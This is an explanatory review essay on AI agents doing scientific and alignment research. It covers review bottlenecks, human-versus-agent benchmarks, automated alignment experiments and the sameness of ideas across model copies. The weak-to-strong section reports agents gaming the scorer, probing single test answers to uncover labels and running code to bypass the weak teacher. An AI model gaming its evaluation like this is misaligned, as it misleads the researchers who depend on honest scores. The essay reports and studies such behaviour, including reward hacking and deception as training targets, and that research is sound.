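Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from the ones before. Reviewers of a 166-page argument normally spend much of their time checking this themselves, and a formal proof removes nearly all of that work. It also avoids most of the errors from imperfect verifiers, which limit repeated sampling.

Somebody still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the one mathematicians care about. If the Lean definition of a smooth force covered only the time before the blowup, the trick of choosing any flow and calling the result *f* would qualify. Lean would accept the proof, and every step would be correct, but the theorem would be almost worthless. Gusev and Bernal Neira list this check among the tasks that reviewers had not finished.

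Checking a formal proof can be quick. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with Claude. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers on an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. The Riemann hypothesis has a short statement, but a theorem about fluids needs definitions of the flow, the force and the energy, and a mistake in any of them could change the theorem's meaning.

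Even when a statement and its proof are correct, mathematicians may not understand why the result is true. Alpöge admitted that his summary of some parts "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Mathematicians had hoped that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would give them ideas to use elsewhere, but a certificate does not supply those ideas. The Clay Mathematics Institute expects reaching human understanding to be "arduous", and its rules require broad acceptance as well as correctness. Reviewers also have to decide whether a result is new, whether it matters and whose earlier ideas it uses. The dispute between OpenAI and Buckmaster is about whose ideas were used, which Lean cannot determine.

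### When production outruns review

In September, OpenAI said that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 other open problems. It also announced an independent group of mathematicians, hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, to advise on assessing such results and help coordinate their release. In October it published 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, as it reported in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026).

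Suppose that a referee needs ten working days per manuscript, seven to check the steps and three to judge the statement, the novelty and the importance. These times are invented, but they allow a rough estimate of the reviewing involved. At 220 working days a year, one referee would need about 33 years to review all 722 manuscripts. If every manuscript had a formal proof, the job would still take almost ten years. As in Amdahl's law, the speedup is limited: a perfect proof checker could make the referee at most 3.3 times as fast, because each manuscript would still need three days of judgment. With formal proofs, a hundred referees could finish in about a month, provided that each subject had enough people who could judge the work.

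Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University met this problem on a smaller scale. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a scope and access to papers and tools, and told them to keep making correct and useful progress, but gave them no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed every result. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in optimisation theory and several areas of physical science. The two researchers estimate that a full review would take them months.

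They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. This is encouraging, but they were judging their own project, had not finished checking it, and could not yet say how much of the work was new. More agents would have added to the backlog of unchecked results without giving them more results they could vouch for. Reviewing agents can reduce the backlog, but then trust in the results depends partly on how often those agents make mistakes.

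Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Among those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. The rest spend a quarter or less, so checking reduces the benefit for most of these scientists but does not cancel it.

People may check AI output less well when several of them use it together. *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) reports on three teams of four AI researchers who had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper. They could freely use Claude, ChatGPT and similar tools, and a silent observer in each team recorded how the team handled the AI's output. Of the 33 interactions logged, the teams accepted the result unchanged in one and modified it in five. The observers recorded no decision for the other 27.

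People may have checked those results without leaving a record, either because they judged them privately or because the observers were too busy to keep up. But the participants also described having trouble keeping up. One team wrote that it had "no time to consume AI generated results", and another stopped using AI to design its experiment. The researchers also gave the problem to an automated system, which produced a complete draft in the time that remained. Nobody scored the quality of that draft or of the teams' papers.

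No team worked without AI or had more time, so the deadline may have caused much of the trouble. The teams themselves attributed it to each person working in a private session with an AI tool, where the others could not see what had led to the results. One team received an AI-written summary full of acronyms that only its author could explain. When asked what they would change, all the teams wanted to do the stages one after another instead of in parallel, and none wanted a stronger model.

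## People and AI agents given the same research problems

The two market studies gave people and AI agents nearly the same question, but nobody could say whose answers were better. Machine-learning research makes a better contest, because a program can often measure how well a new method works. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, set up an early contest of this kind in 2024 with a benchmark called RE-Bench. It has seven research-engineering problems with automatic scoring, and its purpose was to compare agents with human experts under time limits, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

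METR could split an agent's time budget into several shorter attempts and keep only the best result. Eight hours, for example, could be used for one long attempt or sixteen half-hour attempts. Agents did better than people when the total time budget was short, but worse when it was long.

*PaperBench* (2025) reports the same pattern for replicating published AI papers. Its eight human participants had a doctorate in machine learning or were studying for one. Three participants attempted each paper separately, and after a week only the one with the best attempt continued. OpenAI's o1 model was ahead at first, but people overtook it after 24 hours of work. Their scores rose slowly in the first few hours, perhaps because they were still reading the paper.

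### Many attempts or one long one

These results suggest that agents and people gained from extra time in different ways. A person keeps learning about the problem, so her tenth hour builds on the first nine. The agents of that period soon stopped improving and often did better by starting again, but each new start adds less, on average, than the one before.

If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two attempts scores on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. As a rough rule, two four-hour attempts therefore beat one eight-hour attempt if the last four hours would have added less than 0.56 standard deviations to the average score, assuming that short and long attempts vary equally. With 80 hours, the choice is between twenty short attempts and ten long ones, and the threshold falls to 0.33. With 800 hours, it falls to 0.24. A laboratory therefore gains more from researchers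 who can make good use of a long attempt as the total time available increases.

Recent agents make some use of a longer time limit. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2 worked on 29 machine-learning tasks, and their single attempts improved with every increase in the limit. But when several attempts shared a total of six hours and only the best counted, raising the limit per attempt beyond three hours hardly helped. Agents allowed 12 hours finished much sooner than that on average.

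Agents now beat human experts on some scored tasks. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples from 2026, including agents searching for faster ways to train a small language model. Two experiments at Anthropic show that teams of agents can also keep improving their results for days, so the old rule that people win given plenty of time no longer holds for problems like these.

### Nine agents and two researchers

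The earlier of the two experiments, from April 2026, was about weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI models that are more capable than they are. To study this on a small scale, researchers let a weak model provide the training labels for a stronger one and see how much the stronger one learns. They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

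The ceiling is the accuracy that the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 75% of the time has a PGR of 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a task in which a student model predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem in separate sandboxes, sharing a forum and a code store. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

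The difference is huge, but the comparison was uneven. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' time. They also tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which in effect let them practise on the test.

Some agents exploited the scoring by changing their answer to a single test question and seeing whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On a coding version of the task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they did not need the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and they disqualified the entries they caught.

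A fairer test is whether the methods work on other problems. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method, with its design unchanged, reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had scored 0.78, well below the best. The strongest method may therefore still be untested at that scale.

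The nine agents had different starting points, such as looking at the model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. Another team of nine had no assigned starting points. Its members soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. The comparison includes only one team of each kind. In earlier trials, vague directions worked better than detailed ideas written in advance, because many ideas that sounded good failed when an agent tried them.

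### Twenty-eight researchers and ten failures

The August experiment had a larger human group. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten ways in which a language model can misbehave:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user who is wrong
- jailbreaks, in which a disguised request gets the model to help with something harmful
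- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source does not support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

Agents worked on one failure at a time. Four agents first wrote a literature survey, and then five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train that failure out of a small model. In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard, proposed a method and described it in a short paper. After a monitoring agent approved the code, the research agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the model, and the result and code went to a forum for the other agents to build on. The research agent then began a new session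 with a file of notes on what it had tried.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards methods that improve all the benchmarks. A method that closes 40%, 40% and 5% of three gaps scores 20%, although the ordinary average is 28%. A method scores zero if even one benchmark does not improve, or if it clearly damages the model's general abilities.

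The 28 human researchers had all worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They could use AI to search for papers and help with the writing, but the idea had to be their own. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents working that long cost about $128 at the stated rate of $4 an hour each, not counting GPU time. A researcher who used all eight hours cost $1,200.

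Chen and colleagues nevertheless say that this is not a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. Testing and revision matter a great deal when the score is this strict. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's general abilities. A researcher who saw that a single benchmark had not improved might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of their lead may be luck. But their methods improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, which luck alone would not explain.

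The figures for deception make the agents' lead over human researchers look larger than it is. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. This compares the best method from a long search with the average of six untested ideas. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human method, which would mean the human method closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap.

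Those two methods are both based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when a user simply asks. The agents' version adds pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement is true, to teach the model to correct false statements without contradicting true ones. In this case, the agents' advantage seems to have come mostly from testing and refining an idea that an experienced person also had.

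However, starting from human ideas did not help the agents. Thirty runs that began with a human idea did about as well as 30 that did not. For jailbreaks, the researchers also set up seven teams of five agents and gave each agent in a team a different human idea. These teams did no better than teams without human ideas. This does not necessarily contradict the benefit that Wen and colleagues found from varied starting points in April, because they had given their agents vague directions rather than finished proposals.

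In a last test, on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The score covered only the ten failures that the agent was trying to fix, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would behave in general. Still, the result was much better than that of the April attempt on Sonnet 4, perhaps because the agent worked directly on the large model instead of reusing a method from a small one.

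### Two questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that a program cannot easily score. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave agents the main questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. The agents could not find the answers online, and the papers' authors, who had spent months thinking about the same questions, could judge the agents' work.

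One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits that developers control separately by changing its weights. The other, from a group at the University of Toronto, concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when new data differ from the old in a way that makes the predictions much worse, but not when the difference is harmless. It also had to explain why the method depends on this kind of model.

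For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and additional GPU credits. It could create subagents, use the web, and send its drafts to AI reviewers.

The agents completed all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced full manuscripts. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. No agent got stuck on errors it could not resolve, although nine of 11 colleagues had predicted this would happen before the results were known.

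The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, thought the agent had picked its traits by hand and measured them badly. The agent had trained models on text typical of a trait and then mainly counted words typical of that trait, which is close to circular. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had tried a few internal signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work. He called this "a huge leap", although in his own experience those particular signals do fail.

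Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first attempts, but gave them up too quickly. One planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and did not look for a new one in the 110 hours left before the original deadline. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

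GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model, worked on the TabPFN question in Codex and produced a paper with many of the same weaknesses. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before it began to test its main idea on a larger scale.

The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The study had no human control group, and a team of people given six days, instead of the months the original authors had, might have been rejected too. But the reviewers mainly criticized bad choices, and the agents had time left to make better ones.

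### Does automatic scoring explain the difference?

Agents did well in the two Anthropic experiments, where a program or an AI judge could score every attempt, and badly in the experiment where experts had to read the result. But automatic scoring is not enough for agents to do well. The problems in *MLRC-Bench* (2025) come from machine-learning competitions with objective scores, yet the best agent, which used an experimental Gemini model, achieved only 9.3% of the improvement that people had made.

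| Study | Who or what judged the result | People | Agents | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | A program | Experts under time limits | Several attempts, best one kept | Agents on short budgets, people on long ones |
| MLRC-Bench | A program | Top competition entries | Usually up to five hours per attempt | People |
| Wen and colleagues | A program | Two people, seven days | Nine agents, five days | Agents |
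| Chen and colleagues | Programs and AI judges | Up to eight hours per idea, no testing | Five agents, up to 48 hours | Agents |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The original authors | Months of work | One main agent, six days | People |

A score is therefore not enough when the model is weak or has little time. The difference between the last two studies is harder to explain this way, because both used Claude Opus 4.8. But they differ in how much time the people had, how many agents worked together and what counted as success. Chen and colleagues' agents only had to raise a score, and on sycophancy 98% of their methods used the same published technique. A reviewer looking for an original contribution might have rejected those methods too.

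The TabPFN question also had a numerical score, which measures how well an alarm separates harmful changes from harmless ones. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The agent's alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones. Someone could collect many real datasets, hide some of them, and let five agents compete to build the best alarm. The agents might well succeed, but they would still not have explained why the method depends on this kind of model, and the score would not show that the explanation was missing.

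A score helps because it lets a laboratory run 150 attempts and keep the best, whereas 150 papers would have needed 150 expert reviews. AI reviewers might do some of the reviewing, but Kirgis and colleagues could not tell how good they were. The agent's own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, which was correct both times, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record.

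Automatic scoring alone does not stop agents from giving up early. PostTrainBench has it, but people still had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped before its time was up. In the August experiment, the software started a new session after every attempt, so an agent could not end the project by declaring its work finished. Kirgis and colleagues used a similar loop in their GPT-5.6 Sol test, and the agent ran out of money instead.

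Without a reliable score, mistakes may also go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents detect. Nguyen recognised the TabPFN paper's faulty conclusion because he had worked on the same problem. A laboratory that uses agents for questions nobody has studied will not have a reviewer with that experience.

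Mistakes can also go unnoticed when a score measures too little. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 71% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third. The methods in the main experiment carried over much better, but only after people had chosen several benchmarks for each failure and kept another one hidden.

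## How alike copies are, and what that costs

A laboratory that runs 150 attempts and keeps the best one gains little if all 150 are much the same. Copies of one model may well keep producing the same idea, and nobody would notice from a leaderboard that shows only the top score. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, examined whole collections of AI research ideas, not just the best ones.

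### Nearly 38,000 ideas

Tang and Yang took papers from three leading AI conferences and grouped those that cite the same earlier work into 19 research areas, such as graph neural networks and AI fairness. They then drew five related papers from one area, gave their titles and abstracts to an AI system and asked it for a new research idea.

They repeated this for 2,140 sets of five papers, using six open models and four ways of organising the work. In the simplest, a model wrote its idea in one go. In the others, it revised the idea several times, worked through separate stages with AI reviewers, or played both a postdoc and a doctoral student who talked the idea over. The researchers asked for novelty in every prompt, and in one they asked for something "unlike anything seen before". The 51,360 runs produced 37,802 usable ideas.

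Tang and Yang compared these with human papers using an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers. Texts about similar things get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and it falls as the texts have less in common.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to one another within an area | 0.82–0.84 | 0.77 |
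| Similarity to the five starting papers | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Citations | 50.4, for human papers that resemble an AI idea | 54.9, the average for the same area and year |
| Research question already in the starting papers | 85.1% | Not given |
| Methods already in the starting papers | 62.6% | Not given |

AI ideas resembled one another more than human papers in the same area did. Using a different model hardly made the ideas more varied, because ideas from different models were almost as alike as ideas from the same one. AI ideas were also closer to their five starting papers than later human papers that cited at least two of the five were. The AI systems usually kept a question from the starting papers and changed the method. Human papers that closely resembled an AI idea had about 8% fewer citations than the average for their area.

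In a larger version of the study, Tang and Yang collected 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. The AI ideas were less varied than human papers in every field except mathematics, where there was no significant difference. In all 12 fields, the AI ideas also covered fewer of the topics that became prominent the following year.

### How far to trust the comparison

Some of the closeness to the starting papers comes from the study's design. The systems received five similar abstracts, and one prompt called for an idea "grounded in the literature above". The human authors had read much more and wrote later, when the field had moved on. A fairer test would give people the same five abstracts and an afternoon to come up with an idea.

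The lack of variety within an area is harder to explain away, but its size is uncertain. In the first version, AI ideas lay 25% closer to the centre of their area than human papers did (0.091 against 0.121). In the larger version, they lay only 6% closer (0.340 against 0.362). For the larger version, a model first summarised every idea and paper in the same format, which should remove some differences of style, but the fields and models had also changed, so it is unclear why the gap shrank. The starting sets in the first version also overlapped, and ideas with a common source tend to be alike. Tang and Yang drew 2,140 sets of five from 1,035 papers, so each paper appeared about ten times on average.

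The evidence on citations is the weakest. Unpublished ideas have no citations, so Tang and Yang used the citations of human papers whose similarity to the AI ideas was above 0.9. They found only 2,359 such pairs, which left out at least 93% of the AI ideas. The method excluded any idea unlike those already in print, which is the kind the AI was prompted to produce.

The larger version uses the 20 nearest human papers instead, so every idea gets a score. But when Tang and Yang tested this score on 16,500 human papers, its correlation with a paper's own citations was only 0.166, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. They found no citation gap for GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model in the study.

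Citations are also a poor guide to breadth. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes a study of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI received 4.85 times as many citations as those who did not, yet AI adoption shrank the range of topics studied by 4.63%. According to the study, this happened because scientists moved towards areas with plenty of data.

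*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a check that does not depend on citations. The researchers asked scientists to judge AI ideas derived from their own recent preprints, and 6,749 did so. Models without a separate reasoning stage converged on a narrow set of ideas, a "hivemind". This may not apply to newer reasoning models, but stronger models do not necessarily produce more varied ideas. In the larger version of Tang and Yang's study, GPT-5.4's ideas lay closer to the centre of their research area than any other model's, although Tang and Yang tested it on papers from only one year.

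A single AI idea can still look novel. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), experts rated AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, and human ideas 4.84. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) point out in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* that most evaluations judge ideas one at a time like this. An expert who reads one proposal cannot tell that 99 other copies would have written nearly the same thing.

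### Counting similar copies

The cost of similarity depends on what a laboratory does with its copies. Suppose first that *N* copies estimate the same quantity and the laboratory takes the average. Each copy's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average adds up *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances and divides by *N*²:

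(*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²) / *N*² = σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*.

For independent copies the variance would be σ²/*N*, so the correlated copies are worth only

*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred copies count as about nine, and no number of copies can count as more than 1/ρ, or ten. If all of them learned the same mistaken method, averaging removes their individual slips but leaves the mistake. The formula also applies to the share of votes for an answer, since a share is an average of yes and no votes.

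Keeping the best attempt is different. Write the score of copy *i* as

μ + σ(√ρ·*C* + √(1 − ρ)·*Z*ᵢ),

where *C* and all the *Z*ᵢ are independent draws from a standard bell curve. The copies share *C*, which might represent how well their favourite approach suits the task, while *Z*ᵢ is copy *i*'s own luck. Picking the best copy can exploit only the differences in luck. With *a*_N again standing for the average largest of *N* standard draws,

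expected best = μ + σ√(1 − ρ)·*a*_N.

If scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the best of 100 independent attempts scores 75.1 on average. If the correlation between attempts' scores is ρ = 0.5, the best of 100 averages 67.7, about the same as the best of 16 independent attempts.

| Correlation, ρ | 100 copies' worth when averaging | 100 copies' worth when keeping the best |
|---|---|---|
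| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | About 70 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | About 16 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | Fewer than 3 |

Similarity therefore hurts an average or a vote much more than it hurts a search with a good verifier. Adding copies also keeps improving the search. At ρ = 0.5, ten thousand copies count as only two independent ones in an average, but in a search they do about as well as nearly 200.

Neither formula gives the value of ρ for real research agents, and Tang and Yang's similarity of 0.82 is not an estimate of it. Cosine similarity measures how close two texts are in topic, but two ideas on the same topic can succeed or fail for different reasons. The spread that Wang and colleagues measured among their individual agents was between copies of one model. It already leaves out whatever those copies had in common, so it would be wrong to apply the correction again.

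### What conversation does to variety

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents that discussed a research topic and wrote one proposal together. The agents were mostly copies of DeepSeek-V3, and each kind of group held 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics.

The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct texts. To calculate it, they divided a table of the similarities between every pair of texts by the number of texts, found its eigenvalues λᵢ and computed exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ). Two unrelated texts score 2, two identical ones score 1, and two with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75. Experts who compared pairs of sets agreed with the score in 87% of cases.

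Groups whose members played early-career researchers scored 8.08 for variety, while groups of experts from different fields scored only 4.65. An AI judge rated the experts' proposals slightly higher for quality, at 8.50 against 7.88 out of 10. Groups with a senior leader also wrote rather similar proposals, but seniority alone does not explain the loss of variety. Groups with no roles wrote rather similar proposals too, and when all members spoke as equals, senior characters produced more variety than junior ones.

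Adding agents to a group increased variety only slightly, from a score of about 3.1 with three agents to 3.3 with seven. The score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, but each group wrote one proposal per session regardless of its size, so there was no reason to expect variety to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

The study is weaker evidence about the effects of conversation itself, because it mainly compares different kinds of groups with each other rather than with copies that never talk. Within a session, the ideas even grew more varied from round to round while the group settled on a general direction.

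A team can also waste the variety it already has. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested this with an exercise from organisational psychology in which a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness to a crew stranded on the Moon. One of the four agents, the expert, received NASA's reasoning about the items. After four rounds of discussion, the team's ranking had 79% more error than the expert's own. Telling the team who the expert was did not help, and its ranking still had 82% more error. The gap widened as teams grew from two agents to four and eight.

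Transcripts suggest that the agents compromised too much. Non-experts kept proposing rankings between their own and the expert's, and teams that did this more often performed worse. The same habit limited the damage a member could do when told to sabotage the ranking. These agents were copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and current models may defer to experts more readily.

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different models on five benchmarks. They report that the teams scored 6% to 41% below their members' combined coverage, which is the share of questions that at least one member answered correctly. On four of the five benchmarks, the teams were within two percentage points of the best single model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the best model answered 29% correctly and the team 28%, but coverage was 47.5%. The team failed to recognise when a model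 other than the best one was right.

### Making copies differ

Developers can make copies less alike in several ways. The simplest is to change the instructions, as OpenAI did when it encouraged its Navier–Stokes groups to try different approaches.

In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) examined 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions. They recorded the type of model an agent planned to train in each of its first five or so ideas, then calculated the entropy of these choices. The entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of ideas that use type *i*. It is 3 bits when ideas are spread evenly over eight types, and 4 bits when they are spread evenly over sixteen.

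Agents with more varied ideas won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. But the runs fell into two clusters, stronger language models with more varied ideas and weaker ones with less varied ideas, so the correlation may arise because stronger models have learned more methods and also write better code. The software around the model also affected variety. With OpenAI's o3, two types of method made up 70% of the first ideas in one system, while four types made up 68% in another.

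Audran-Reiss and colleagues then ran an experiment with DeepSeek R1 on 22 of the tasks. They replaced their usual prompts, which asked for varied ideas, with prompts that asked for similar ones. The share of attempts that won a medal fell from 45.5% to 38.6% in one agent system and from 47.0% to 38.6% in another. About half of the drop came from two tasks where the agents kept trying the same language model and running out of time. Variety helped there because an agent with several plans was more likely to have one it could carry out.

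The experiment changed more than variety, however. The new prompts also dropped the usual advice to start with a simple idea and move on to more complex ones, so some medals may have been lost because agents tried something too complicated first.

The medal rate stayed between 44% and 46% as the sampling temperature rose from 0.05 to 2. More random wording does not necessarily lead to a different plan, and it may make the code worse.

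*FML-bench* (2026) tested agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks and found that their final performance was significantly associated with settling early on a direction, but not with the variety of their solutions. A simple agent that always improved its current best solution nearly matched the best of the more elaborate ones. This approach tended to do well when improvements were easy to find, while broader searches did better when improvements were rare. An agent that searched more widely only after its progress stalled beat all six others. These results suggest that variety is most useful once the obvious improvements have run out.

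Mixing models from different developers should also help, provided that they make different mistakes. Suppose that a laboratory averages the answers of a very large number of copies, divided equally among *m* models. If the correlation is ρ_same between copies of one model and ρ_diff between copies of different models, the whole group counts as

*m* / (ρ_same + (*m* − 1)ρ_diff)

independent copies. With ρ_same = 0.5, one model can never count as more than two. Five models count as 5.6 if ρ_diff is 0.1, but only as 2.4 if it is 0.4. Tang and Yang's results suggest that research ideas are closer to the second case, since a change of model made so little difference. When Chen, Tong and colleagues mixed models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, the same kinds of group remained the most and least varied.

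Isolation has better support. In Chen, Tong and colleagues' experiments, the initial ideas were most varied when each agent wrote down its own before any discussion, as research on human brainstorming would predict. Dividing agents into subgroups kept them criticising one another for longer, which fits the result that ten teams of ten did better than one team of 100. But subgroups reduced variety for o1-mini, a reasoning model, and GPT-5.1's proposals stayed within a narrow range under every arrangement the researchers tried.

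Developers could also fine-tune copies on different material to give them different knowledge and habits, though none of these studies tested this. Ordinary training may even make copies more alike, since Chen, Tong and colleagues found that models with stronger alignment training, which teaches them to behave as people want, wrote more similar proposals that were hardly any better. Fine-tuned copies would also lose some advantages of shared weights, such as reusing one another's stored results.

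## Models of a fully automated research lab

Forecasters who want to know how fast a laboratory full of AI researchers would work cannot model every duplicated experiment and missed message. They usually combine all such losses, including those from similar copies, into the parallelization exponent λ, and put it into an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of progress = θ·*L*^λ·*A*^φ.

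*A* is the level of technology, and the rate of progress is how much *A* rises in a year. *L* is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that converts their effort into progress. The exponent λ normally lies between 0 and 1. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate by 2^λ, which is 1.41 if λ is 0.5. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects further progress. It is positive if earlier discoveries speed up later ones, and negative if they slow later ones down by using up the easy ideas.

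Percentage growth is often more useful. Dividing both sides by *A* gives

growth rate = θ·*L*^λ·*A*^(−β), where β = 1 − φ.

If β is above 0, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth. For example, if λ and β are both 0.5, the growth rate halves by the time technology has quadrupled, and the laboratory needs four times as many researchers to restore it.

### Thirty times the speed or thirty copies

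Suppose one researcher and her experiments speed up by a factor of 30. She now makes a year's progress in about 12 days. If the laboratory instead makes 30 copies of her at normal speed and λ is 0.5, the rate of progress rises by a factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5. The fast researcher finishes each step before she plans the next, whereas the copies all start at the same time and may choose the same step.

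With λ = 0.4, a thousand researchers achieve 1,000^0.4, or about 16, times as much as one. A company with a thousand researchers could then replace them all with one average employee who works 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe. But the same exponent implies that a thousand researchers achieve 2.5 times as much as a hundred, which is quite plausible. A value of λ that suits expanding an existing lab may therefore be wrong for the first few researchers.

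The choice of λ matters more as the number of copies grows.

| Copies | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 63 | 178 |
| 1 million | 251 | 3,981 | 31,623 |

### Where the values come from

Forecasters mostly choose λ by judgment. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 0.6 and say they know of no good evidence for it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for research across the whole economy.

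Historical data cannot easily settle the matter, because they mainly reveal the ratio of λ to β. If technology grows at a steady percentage rate, the effect of more researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. That means λ times the growth rate of researchers equals β times the growth rate of technology, or

λ/β = growth of technology / growth of researchers.

Suppose the number of researchers grows by 10% a year and technology by 5%. The ratio of technology growth to researcher growth is then 0.5, which fits λ = 0.5 and β = 1 just as well as λ = 1 and β = 2. A sudden change in the number of researchers could show which pair is right, because λ affects progress immediately while β takes effect only as discoveries accumulate. But when a laboratory doubles its staff, it usually changes its budget, equipment and goals too.

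Even a good estimate of λ for people might not apply to copies. When a human laboratory expands, it may have to hire less able people, train them and add managers, all of which lowers the measured λ. Copies avoid much of this, but they are more alike than people, so they may duplicate each other's work more. It is unclear which effect is larger, and it probably depends on how the copies are organised.

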